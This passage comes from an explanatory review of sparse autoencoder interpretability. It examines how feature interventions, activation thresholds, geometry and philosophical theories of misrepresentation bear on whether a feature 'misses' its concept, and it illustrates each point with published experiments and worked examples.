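*F* and *G* agree on every observed activation because the added term is zero there. But if an intervention adds a vector **d** to one of these activations, they differ by $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{d}$. Two networks could therefore give the same output on every example in a study but respond differently when someone changes a feature.

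Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of about 35% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first by its activations hardly changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate a broader pattern. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, linear probes correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in only 17% to 35% of cases. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

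The two basic interventions on feature *i*, with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, are

$$\text{removal: }\mathbf{x}-a_i\mathbf{d}_i\qquad\text{switching on: }\mathbf{x}+s\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *s* is a strength that the researcher chooses. On a miss, $a_i$ is zero, so removal changes nothing. Removal can show only what the feature contributes to its hits. Switching the feature on shows what it would do on an input where it is normally silent.

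In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* gave well-known examples of switching features on. When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both features were inactive in the original contexts, so these effects support the features' labels independently of the examples that inspired those labels.

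However, these experiments reveal little about how broad the concepts are. A bridge fits the label "transit infrastructure", but it also fits the narrower theme of that feature's published examples, which is crossings that people have to use. The researchers also set the features far above any activation they had recorded, so the experiments don't show what the decoder direction does at the levels found in ordinary text.

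With the code error feature set high, the model predicted an error message for code with no bug. With the feature set to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These results suggest that the feature affects how the model handles bugs, but they do not show which kinds of bug it covers.

Removal experiments in the same paper show that strong activation is a poor guide to whether the model uses a feature. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. The "California" feature ranked 97th by activation but was one of the five most important for the answer. When the question was about the team's biggest rival, removing "California" had little effect. A comparison of hits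 and misses should therefore use the same question for both, because a feature can look unused when answering the question doesn't require it.

Even with the task fixed, a feature's effect can differ from one hit to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed one feature of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They scaled each set of changes to a vector $\mathbf{v}_c$ of length 1, then averaged the similarity over all pairs of the *n* contexts:

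$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_{c'}$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the output in the same direction every time. When agreement was low, the researchers looked for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions or a small set of directions that account for all the changes.

Researchers compared two groups of features from three SAEs. "Value-like" features help store facts, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features are active during an operation such as copying an earlier word, whatever the word is.

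| Type of feature | Number analysed | One consistent direction | Some other simple pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like | 10,632 | 25 | About 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE |
| Pointer-like | 239 | 3 | 3 |

The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task in which it qualified. The effects of these features varied, probably because copying "apple" and copying "car" make different words more likely, but the features still mattered for the tasks. In one SAE, removing nine of them together cut accuracy on a word-matching task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

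A difference in effect between hits and misses is therefore weak evidence for a subconcept unless it is clearly larger than the usual variation among hits. The study covers only one layer of one model, and many features showed no pattern that the method could classify.

### When the effect is broader than the firing

A feature can also affect more kinds of text than those that activate it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, notes that steering one feature can disturb unrelated features and have different effects in different contexts. If switching on a feature changes many kinds of text, some of those changes may be side effects rather than part of the feature's concept.

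A feature that fails to steer the model may still be a good detector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations closely matched their associated words were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. Features whose associated words matched their effect on the model's output worked much better.

Removing a feature, too, tests only its decoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* selected features whose decoder directions pointed to a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "cold". In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing one of these features changed the score of its top word more than removing a matched feature did. This confirms that the decoder's effect was predictable, but the test didn't measure how many passages on cold things the feature misses.

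*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using artificial data. It found features that matched a true direction almost perfectly and could steer the network, but were useless for detecting the concept. This happened when the network represented two concepts along opposite directions. So even if switching on the "brain sciences" feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about neuroscience in general, the feature could still miss most passages on the subject.

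## Graded responses and concepts without sharp edges

In partial absorption, the same weak activation can count as a hit in one test and a miss in another. The threshold matters without absorption too. Many features respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to related ones, so the same feature can appear to detect a broad concept or a narrow one, depending on the threshold.

### How the threshold changes the concept

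The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a clear example of a graded response. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while some of its weaker ones are on references to related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

| Passages (invented data) | Number | Any activation | At least half the maximum |
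|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Other landmarks | 400 | 300 | 5 |

If any activation counts, the feature has a sensitivity of 80% to "landmarks", but only 25% of its activations concern the bridge. With the stricter threshold, its sensitivity to "landmarks" falls to 19%, while its sensitivity and specificity for "Golden Gate Bridge" are 90% and 95%. A researcher who used the label "landmarks" and the stricter threshold would count 405 misses, 303 of which would disappear if any activation counted.

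The concept needs a threshold too. Because Turner and colleagues at Anthropic used relevance ratings to find the concept, their sensitivity figures depend on both an activation threshold *t* and a rating threshold *r*:

$$\text{sensitivity}(t,r)=P(\text{activation}>t\mid\text{rating}\ge r)$$

Raising *t* can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged. Raising *r* often increases it, as it did for the best tourist attractions feature, because the remaining snippets are clearer examples.

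To see how specificity changes with activation strength, *Scaling Monosemanticity* had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four features. Claude rated all the examples with strong activations as highly consistent with the feature's label, but those with weaker activations fit less well. One weak example for the transit infrastructure feature was a set of mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. This rounding would also turn every weak response to a real example of the concept into a miss.

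### Why a response might be weak

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible explanations for weak activations without choosing between them. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. In that case, a passage about an unnamed red bridge in a foggy city should activate the bridge feature weakly, and adding the name should activate it strongly. Or it might represent typicality, with the feature responding most to central examples and less to related ideas. A passage about Alcatraz would then activate it weakly even if the passage left no doubt about its subject.

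The weak responses may also come from interference between directions that are not quite at right angles. If the bridge feature's encoder has a similarity of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated concept, and that concept is present at strength 10, it adds 1 to the feature's score even though the text has nothing to do with a bridge. A poorly trained SAE could also mix several concepts in one feature, in which case a better SAE should remove the weak responses. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong. A label like "San Francisco sights, especially the bridge" might predict the strong and weak activations equally well.

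Which explanation is correct matters for counting misses. A threshold that removes weak activations discards information about the concept if those activations represent confidence or typicality, but not if they come from interference.

Work on image networks shows that typicality can produce graded responses without any SAE. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons that respond to curves in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from curves close to the neuron's preferred shape and angle, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat, at slightly the wrong angle, or otherwise imperfect. These neurons are part of the network itself, so a badly trained SAE cannot explain their graded responses.

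The same study shows how hard it is to measure a graded detector's sensitivity. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. Labelling errors could explain much of this. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve, and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the others as curves. Even a perfect detector would then appear to have a sensitivity of about 9%, because the false curves would outnumber the real ones by about ten to one.

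For this reason, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size rather than reporting the neuron's recall. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. Many of the other images that activated it contained subtle curves that the labeller had missed.

### When other features set the threshold

In a ReLU SAE, each feature's offset sets a fixed threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest scores, so a feature's threshold depends on the other features and changes from one input to the next. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE that keeps the top two of three features. For a single input number *x*, the first feature always scores 1, the second scores *x* + 2, and the third scores 2 − *x*.

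| *x* | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Score of feature 3 | Features that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Feature 1 is inactive whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Someone who knew only when it fires might look for a concept that covers both ends of the scale but not the middle, although the feature's score does not separate the ends from the middle.

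Competition can also remove false alarms. Let *C* be the inputs that contain the concept, *P* those on which the feature's score is positive, and *I* those in *P* on which other features outrank it. Compared with a feature that fires on all of *P*, the total probability of an error changes by

$$P(C\cap I)-P((P\setminus C)\cap I)$$

where $P(\cdot)$ is the probability that an input falls in a set. The first term is the new misses and the second is the false alarms that disappear. A researcher can tell whether competition caused a miss by reading the feature's score before the cutoff, as Zhang and colleagues did in their absorption experiments.

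### Concepts and features as sets

Thresholds can only move a feature's boundary, and some concepts have a shape that no single boundary fits. To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set *C* of inputs to which it applies, and a feature as the set $N_i$ of inputs on which it fires. They also consider a group *M* of features that must all fire together, which picks out the set

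$$\theta_M=\bigcap_{i\in M}N_i$$

A feature or group can then match a concept by three increasingly strict standards.

| Standard | What the feature or group must do | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fire on the whole concept, except for cases with probability zero | $\mu(C\setminus\theta_M)=0$ |
| Separation | Fire on the whole concept and on no other input in the data | $\theta_M=C$ within the data |
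| Approximation | Match the concept throughout activation space, with an error of at most ε | $\nu(C\,\Delta\,\theta_M)\le\varepsilon$ |

Here μ gives the probability of a set of inputs in the data, ν does the same for the whole activation space, and Δ gives the points that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Detection requires a sensitivity of 1 but has no requirement for specificity, so a feature that always fires detects every concept. Separation requires both to be 1. Approximation also counts regions where the data contain no examples, because a feature that fits every tested passage may still fire on unfamiliar kinds of input.

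Zhang and colleagues prove when separation is possible for ReLU features, each of which fires on one side of a flat boundary. Their condition uses the convex hull of a set, written Conv, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains it. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If *D* is all the data outside the concept, one feature can separate the concept exactly when

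$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

The bar adds the points on the edge of a set, so the two hulls must not touch. A feature's score is linear before the ReLU, so its score at an average of several points is the average of their scores. If the score is positive on all of *C*, it is positive throughout the hull of *C*. If it is zero or negative on all of *D*, the same is true throughout the hull of *D*. A point in both hulls would have a score that is both positive and not positive, which is impossible. If the hulls do not touch, a suitable boundary always exists halfway between their two closest points, at right angles to the line that joins them.

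A group of features can separate a concept under a weaker condition:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$$

Other data may now surround the concept, as long as none of it lies inside the concept's hull. Each feature in the group can separate the concept from a different part of the surrounding data.

### A concept that one feature cannot isolate

Suppose a network represents five equally common concepts as points in a plane:

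```
               North
                 |
                 |
   West ------ Centre ------ East
                 |
                 |
               South
```

Centre is halfway between West and East, so any feature's score there, before the ReLU, is the average of its scores at those two points. If the feature fires on Centre, it must also fire on West or East, and by the same argument on North or South. At most a third of its firings can therefore be on Centre. Even with perfect sensitivity, its F1 score for Centre is at most 0.5, whatever the threshold.

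Two features can isolate Centre together. If the outer points lie 3 units from Centre, the features can have the scores 2 − *x* − *y* and 2 + *x* + *y*.

| Concept | Position (*x*, *y*) | Score of feature A | Score of feature B | Both fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| East | (3, 0) | −1 | 5 | No |
| North | (0, 3) | −1 | 5 | No |
| West | (−3, 0) | 5 | −1 | No |
| South | (0, −3) | 5 | −1 | No |

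Only the combination of the two features has a simple label, and either one alone would look like a poor detector of Centre or a mixture of three unrelated concepts.

The same arrangement can produce misses. Suppose the broad concept is "outer", meaning the four surrounding points. A feature that does not fire on Centre can fire on at most one of West and East and one of North and South, so it misses at least half of the concept. Requiring several features to fire together does not help, because Centre lies inside the convex hull of the outer points. The SAE would need several features, each covering part of "outer". This would look like splitting, even if the network treated all four points alike.

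The theorems show what is possible with freely chosen weights, but training may not find those weights. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial dataset with eight clusters in a plane and examined one cluster that the others surrounded. The best single ReLU feature had an F1 score of 0.41, while a group of seven reached 0.89. For a cluster at the edge, one feature could reach a perfect score, as the theorem predicts. But in one SAE, the best feature for that cluster scored only 0.48, and it took a group of three to reach almost 1. A concept can therefore require several features because of its shape or because the features are poorly placed.

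Geometry can also make concepts look nested when they aren't. In a second artificial dataset, the concepts overlapped but none contained another. For each concept, the researchers took all the features that fired on every one of its training examples and found the region where they fired together. The region for a concept near the middle covered 92 to 95% of its neighbour further out, while the neighbour's region covered 70 to 73% of the inner concept. A researcher who looked only at the firings might mistake the outer concept for a subconcept of the inner one.

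### Photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues then tested concepts from real data. They trained SAEs on a vision model's representations of Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and on embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews. For each class or star rating, they ranked the features by F1 score and required the top few, up to 20, to fire together.

Groups of features often improved on single ReLU features. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, using five features raised the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.77 in one SAE. For sentences from one-star reviews, using three features raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59. Across both datasets, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with a group. But when TopK SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 had their best score with a single TopK feature. TopK features compete to be active, which can give one of them a more complex boundary than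 any single ReLU feature can have.

In very sparse SAEs, adding features usually lowered the score, perhaps because each feature covered a different part of the concept and few inputs activated them all. Splitting would produce this pattern, and requiring any one of the features to fire would work better than requiring all of them.

In another test, the researchers left tench out of the SAEs' training data. The best group of ReLU features then had a specificity of 94% for tench but missed 39% of the tench photographs. Tench was the easiest class to separate in the vision model's representations, and a linear classifier made almost no errors on the data used to fit it, so the vision model did not cause the misses. When the SAEs' training data included tench, the F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.87, and a single TopK feature reached 0.98. An SAE can therefore miss part of a concept because its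 training data did not include the concept.

The Yelp results are harder to interpret because each sentence has the rating of its whole review, so a complaint in a four-star review counts as a four-star sentence. A linear classifier found one-star sentences easiest to separate and four-star sentences hardest. This could also happen if the embeddings place ratings roughly along a line, because one boundary can cut off the end of a line, but isolating a section near the middle takes two.

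### Features that divide a continuous quantity

Star ratings come in steps, but some concepts, such as the angle of a curve, vary continuously and have no natural boundaries. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 each cover part of the range of angles. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated images of curves, each neuron responded most strongly at a particular angle and gradually less on either side, in a roughly bell-shaped pattern. As a curve rotated out of one neuron's range, that neuron stopped firing and another started.

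Suppose a neuron's response to a curve at angle *θ*, as a fraction of its maximum, is

$$a(\theta)=e^{-(\theta-\theta_0)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\theta_0$ is its preferred angle and σ sets the width of the response. If σ is 20°, a threshold of half the maximum gives the neuron a range of 47°. A threshold of a tenth gives it 86°. Neither limit marks a change in what the network represents. Under the label "curves", the neuron misses most curves, but a label that gives a precise range would be misleading too. A plot of its response against the angle describes it better.

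Such plots can also reveal real gaps. The ten neurons left two large ranges of angles and some smaller ones poorly covered. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help fill these gaps. In drawings of artificial curves, barely visible changes to a curve could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Some misses near the edge of a neuron's range may therefore reflect this fragility rather than a meaningful difference in angle.

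Language models represent some continuous quantities too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters are in a line of text so that it can start a new line at the right place. As the count rises, the model's representation of it moves along a curve in activation space. A family of features divides the curve, with each feature most active over one range of counts. If one of these features were labeled "about 40 characters into the line" and didn't activate at 47, that might or might not be a miss, because neither the label nor the network sets a cutoff for "about 40".

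A description of such a path's shape may also fit only part of a quantity's range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's character-count representation with a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. The helix explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to represent a continuous concept. A group of features can act like coordinates and together describe every position, or each feature can act as a landmark for one place. On a circle of radius 1, a ReLU feature can do either, depending on its offset *b*. If its encoder points towards the angle *φ*, its activation at angle *θ* is

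$$a(\theta)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\theta-\varphi)+b)$$

The feature fires on half the circle when *b* = 0. When *b* = −0.9, it fires on an arc of about 52°, so seven such features could just cover the circle.

Retraining the SAE could then move all the boundaries, as with the features that shared a plane in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. As a group, the features could still reliably cover the whole quantity.

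### When a circle has gaps

Days of the week seemed a natural example of a continuous circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to find circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested testing whether such a circle is one continuous concept or a collection of separate ones. If the network represents midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of continuity.

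The 2024 paper found such shifts, with early times moving a day's representation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined them more closely in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

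Gupta and colleagues then moved the representation halfway towards a neighbouring day, and the hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the representation equally far in a direction that distinguishes late times from early ones shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but apparently not as a position between two days. They conclude that the circle works more like seven separate points.

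If so, the boundary between a "Tuesday" feature and a "Wednesday" feature would fall in a nearly empty region, and its exact position would matter little. For the angle of a curve, by contrast, there are examples arbitrarily close to any boundary, on both sides. But days of the week may be an unusually favourable case, since there are only seven and each has its own word. The researchers did not test concepts that vary continuously.

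Their results also show two ways a reliable weekday feature could respond weakly. When a prompt was equally uncertain between two days, the representation usually still pointed towards one of them but sat 21 to 27% closer to the centre of the circle. A feature for that day would probably fire less strongly, as the confidence explanation predicts. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the representations of all seven days together, often by more than half the circle's radius, and largely preserved their arrangement. A shift that large could put a clear mention of Tuesday below a feature's fixed threshold, even though the model could still tell it apart from the other days. The study did not examine SAE features, so it does not show how often either happens.

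### How an SAE's design limits the shapes it can detect

A ReLU feature fires on half of the plane because of its SAE's design. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the shapes of the regions where features fire for several designs. ReLU SAEs work best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, as do JumpReLU SAEs, which set scores below a learned threshold to zero. TopK SAEs instead assume that concepts lie at different angles from the origin and each need the same number of dimensions.

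To test the first assumption, the researchers placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could cut off the distant clusters but not the nearer ones. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 on a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a nearer one. TopK features performed poorly on both.

A second experiment used five concepts that needed 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained at least 80% of the variance in a concept only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions the concept needed. The same value of *k* could therefore be enough for one concept and far too low for another. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more features for the larger concepts.

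Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both limits. Each feature has a learned point $\mathbf{w}_i$ in activation space, and its activation depends on the squared distance from the input to that point:

$$\mathbf{a}=\mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\,\mathbf{d}),\qquad d_i=|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}_i|^2$$

Sparsemax turns these values into activations that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. λ controls how many features remain active. A feature can respond to the area around its point, so it can isolate a concept that others surround. In the cluster experiment, SpaDE features reached an F1 score of 1 on both the distant and the nearer cluster. They also did best on parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, and on the ten Imagenette classes.

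SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the experiments covered only concepts that never occur together. It can also make features too narrow. In the cluster experiment, it split one concept into two groups, and the researchers warn that strong sparsity may produce features for special cases instead of general concepts. A new SAE design can therefore isolate a concept that the previous design could not, but it can also introduce divisions that are not in the data.

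## Whether a feature has one correct concept

In the invented neuroscience example, "a poor detector of neuroscience" and "a good detector of neuroscience books and courses" describe the same firings. Retraining, probes and interventions can provide evidence for one description over the other, but only if there is a fact about which is correct, and there may not always be one.

### Many concepts fit the same firings

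Suppose a researcher tests a feature and it fires on some of the passages. Any concept that includes those passages and excludes the other tested ones fits the results perfectly, whatever it says about the rest of the world's text. If *m* passages remain untested, the number of such concepts is

$$2^m$$

Ten untested passages leave 1,024 possibilities. A concept that doesn't fit can also be repaired. If *M* is the set of misses for a concept *C*, and *A* is the set of false alarms, then the concept

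$$(C\setminus M)\cup A$$

matches the firings exactly. The invented feature is therefore a perfect detector of "neuroscience, except for these 710 passages, plus these ten others".

Saul Kripke gave a well-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may be following the rule "plus", or a rule called "quus" that gives the same answers when both numbers are below 57 and the answer 5 otherwise. How the person would answer larger sums doesn't settle which rule they are following, because people make mistakes. For example, a person who always forgets to carry might be adding badly or following some other rule correctly.

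An SAE feature's encoder is a formula with a definite output for every activation vector, so there is a fact about whether the feature would fire on an untested passage. But the formula doesn't determine which of its outputs, if any, are errors.

Most of the concepts that fit a feature's known firings are useless lists, which we can exclude by requiring a label to predict new firings. Several ordinary labels may still pass, and a label that predicts well on one set of new examples can fail on another. Zhang and colleagues report that a rule describing the main feature for the letter B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. A different mix of examples could by itself cause a drop this large. If a rule catches 93% of the tokens that activate a feature and wrongly includes 7% of the others, its F1 is 0.93 when half the tokens activate the feature,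 but 0.57 when only 5% do.

SAE features can get convincing labels even in a network with random weights, such as the untrained copy of GPT-2. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such cases to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Probes and several other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. They also discuss identifiability, or whether the available evidence could single out one explanation at all. More data can help with ordinary statistical error, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same data.

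### The same neuron on different datasets

In practice, researchers can get conflicting answers even with ordinary concepts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of text could suggest a single simple concept, while its top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this to the shape of BERT's activation space and to the small part of English that each collection covers. The top sentences are only the ones that activate the neuron most within their collection, and what distinguishes them there may not distinguish the top sentences in another.

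In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that classifies photographs of scenes (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*). They used NetDissect, a program that labels a neuron with the concept that best matches its strong activations. When they ran it on two sets of photographs in which people had marked the objects, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two sets.

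| Neuron | Label from ADE20k photographs | Label from Pascal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant |
| 435 | Runway | Airplane |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle |

The first two pairs count as similar and the last two as very different. When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked neurons like neuron 239, the label from one dataset usually scored too low in the other to count as a match, which makes it less likely that neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses. They suspect the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k.

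Probes had the same problem. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers learned one direction from ADE20k and another from Pascal. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was less than 0.1. A probe trained on one dataset may therefore be a poor standard for deciding what a feature should detect. The network could still have a common direction for each concept despite the low similarity. Suppose both learned directions have length 1 and a component of 0.3 along a common direction, and the rest of each is specific to its dataset and at right angles to the rest of the other. Their cosine similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

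A larger and more varied dataset would remove some of these conflicts, but someone has to decide which inputs belong in it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) calls for testing recent neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens known to disrupt models, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. If a "neuroscience" feature also fires on gibberish, we could add gibberish to its concept or call the firing a malfunction. The choice depends on what the feature is supposed to do, which a record of its firings doesn't show.

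### Why a detector must be able to be wrong

Philosophers face the same difficulty in explaining how a mental state can be about something. The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever triggers it. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that this makes error impossible. Suppose horses usually trigger a person's "horse" thought, but a cow on a dark night sometimes triggers it too. We would say the person mistook the cow for a horse. On the simple theory, however, the thought represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is correct both times. This is called the disjunction problem because anything that triggers the thought by mistake can be added to what it represents with an "or".

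Adding exceptions to a concept removes misses, just as adding alternatives with "or" removes false alarms. If a feature represents whatever activates it, an input that doesn't activate it lies outside its concept, and the feature has missed nothing. The "S" feature that doesn't activate on "short" becomes a perfect detector of "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words".

Nobody expects every horse to trigger a thought of a horse, since a horse may be behind a wall. A language model, however, processes the whole passage, so missing information is a less likely reason for a feature not to activate, although the relevant information may still not have reached the layer the SAE reads.

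Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct responses, but not the reverse. If horses stopped triggering the "horse" thought, cows would stop too, but horses would still trigger it if cows didn't. This explains why the cow is a false alarm. It helps much less with misses, because a missed input triggers no response that could depend on another.

### What the frog's detector represents

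Other theories rely on function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why animals evolved hearts. Likewise, a detector can have the function of detecting something even if it gives false alarms or misses cases.

The standard example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving things. A frog will snap at almost any small object that moves like an insect but will starve among dead flies because they don't move. The frog may have a poor detector of food or a good detector of small dark moving things.

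| Philosopher | What the detector represents | Moving pellet | Motionless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Millikan | Frog food | False alarm | Miss |
| Karen Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct response | Outside the concept |
| Fred Dretske | Possibly no single thing | Unclear | Unclear |

Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), decides what a signal represents by looking at the systems that use it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it brought them food, so on her account the detector's signal represents food, not darkness or motion. Neander replied in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) that when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is doing what it evolved to do. If a sick frog snapped at a snail, its detector would have failed at its own task. Neander's account fits the way biologists describe the detector, but it leaves out why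 the detector was useful.

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but recognised in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that this can leave open what the state represents. Some bacteria use internal magnets to swim away from oxygen, which is toxic to them, and a bar magnet can lead them towards it. We could call this an error about oxygen or a correct response to a magnetic field. Dretske thought that what a state represents becomes definite only in animals that can learn to recognise the same thing in several ways, since that thing may be all that the different triggers have in common.

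Fodor objected that evolution can't settle which of two descriptions is correct if they always apply to the same things. If every small dark moving thing in the frog's habitat was food, a detector for small dark moving things would have been as useful as a detector for food. Defenders of Neander's view can reply that size, darkness and motion cause the cells to respond, whereas nutritional value doesn't. That reply favours the description closest to the detector's mechanism, and in a neural network that description may be very different from any label a person would write.

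### A feature has several possible functions

Jacqueline Harding applied this debate to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). For Harding, part of a model represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property, the model uses this information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding uses probes to make these requirements testable. For example, a researcher can change the activations so that a probe detects a property the input lacks, then check whether the model behaves as if the property were present.

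These requirements explain why a probe's success isn't enough, but they apply to a property that someone has already proposed. If "neuroscience" and "neuroscience books and courses" both meet them, we need another reason to choose between the two. The requirement of use is also harder to apply to an SAE feature than to a part of the network, because later layers receive the feature's output only if researchers replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

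The network and the SAE also have different training goals, which provide different standards of error. The network's training rewarded predicting text, and the first letter of "short" is sometimes useful for that. The SAE's training rewarded the "S" feature for not activating on "short", so by the SAE's standard, not activating is correct. Calling this a miss means judging the feature by how well it captures a direction that the network uses.

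That standard is more sensible for someone who wants to understand the network. But people can also give a feature a function by using it for something. If a company uses a "harmful requests" feature to block harmful requests, it is an error when the feature doesn't fire on requests for help with fraud, regardless of what training rewarded.

Choosing a standard doesn't always identify one correct concept. If two properties always occurred together in the network's training text, training could not have favoured one over the other. Fodor raised the same objection to evolutionary functions. The network may respond differently to the two properties in new text, but someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is correct.

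### The concept as a set of inputs

Another option is to accept that a feature's concept is the set of inputs that activate it. Zhang and colleagues contrast a Platonic view, in which a concept exists independently of its instances, with a class-nominalist view, in which a concept is the set of things it applies to. They adopt the second because researchers already interpret features through examples, and because sets make it possible to measure the mismatch between human and model concepts.

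Their results suggest that matches are rare. For each letter, they found the feature that fired on the fewest tokens overall while covering at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Across 36 SAEs, only 5% of these features approximately matched the letter. They also tested 58,104 pairs of concepts in which every instance of one is an instance of the other, such as tokens that start with "tw" and tokens that start with "t". Only 0.8% of the pairs had features nested in the same way. For 39%, they found the same feature for both concepts. A prefix usually fell under the features for both its first and second letters, and the smaller of these features became its closest parent, so "tw" ended up under "w". A feature can therefore track something narrower than its label without tracking a subconcept that people would recognise.

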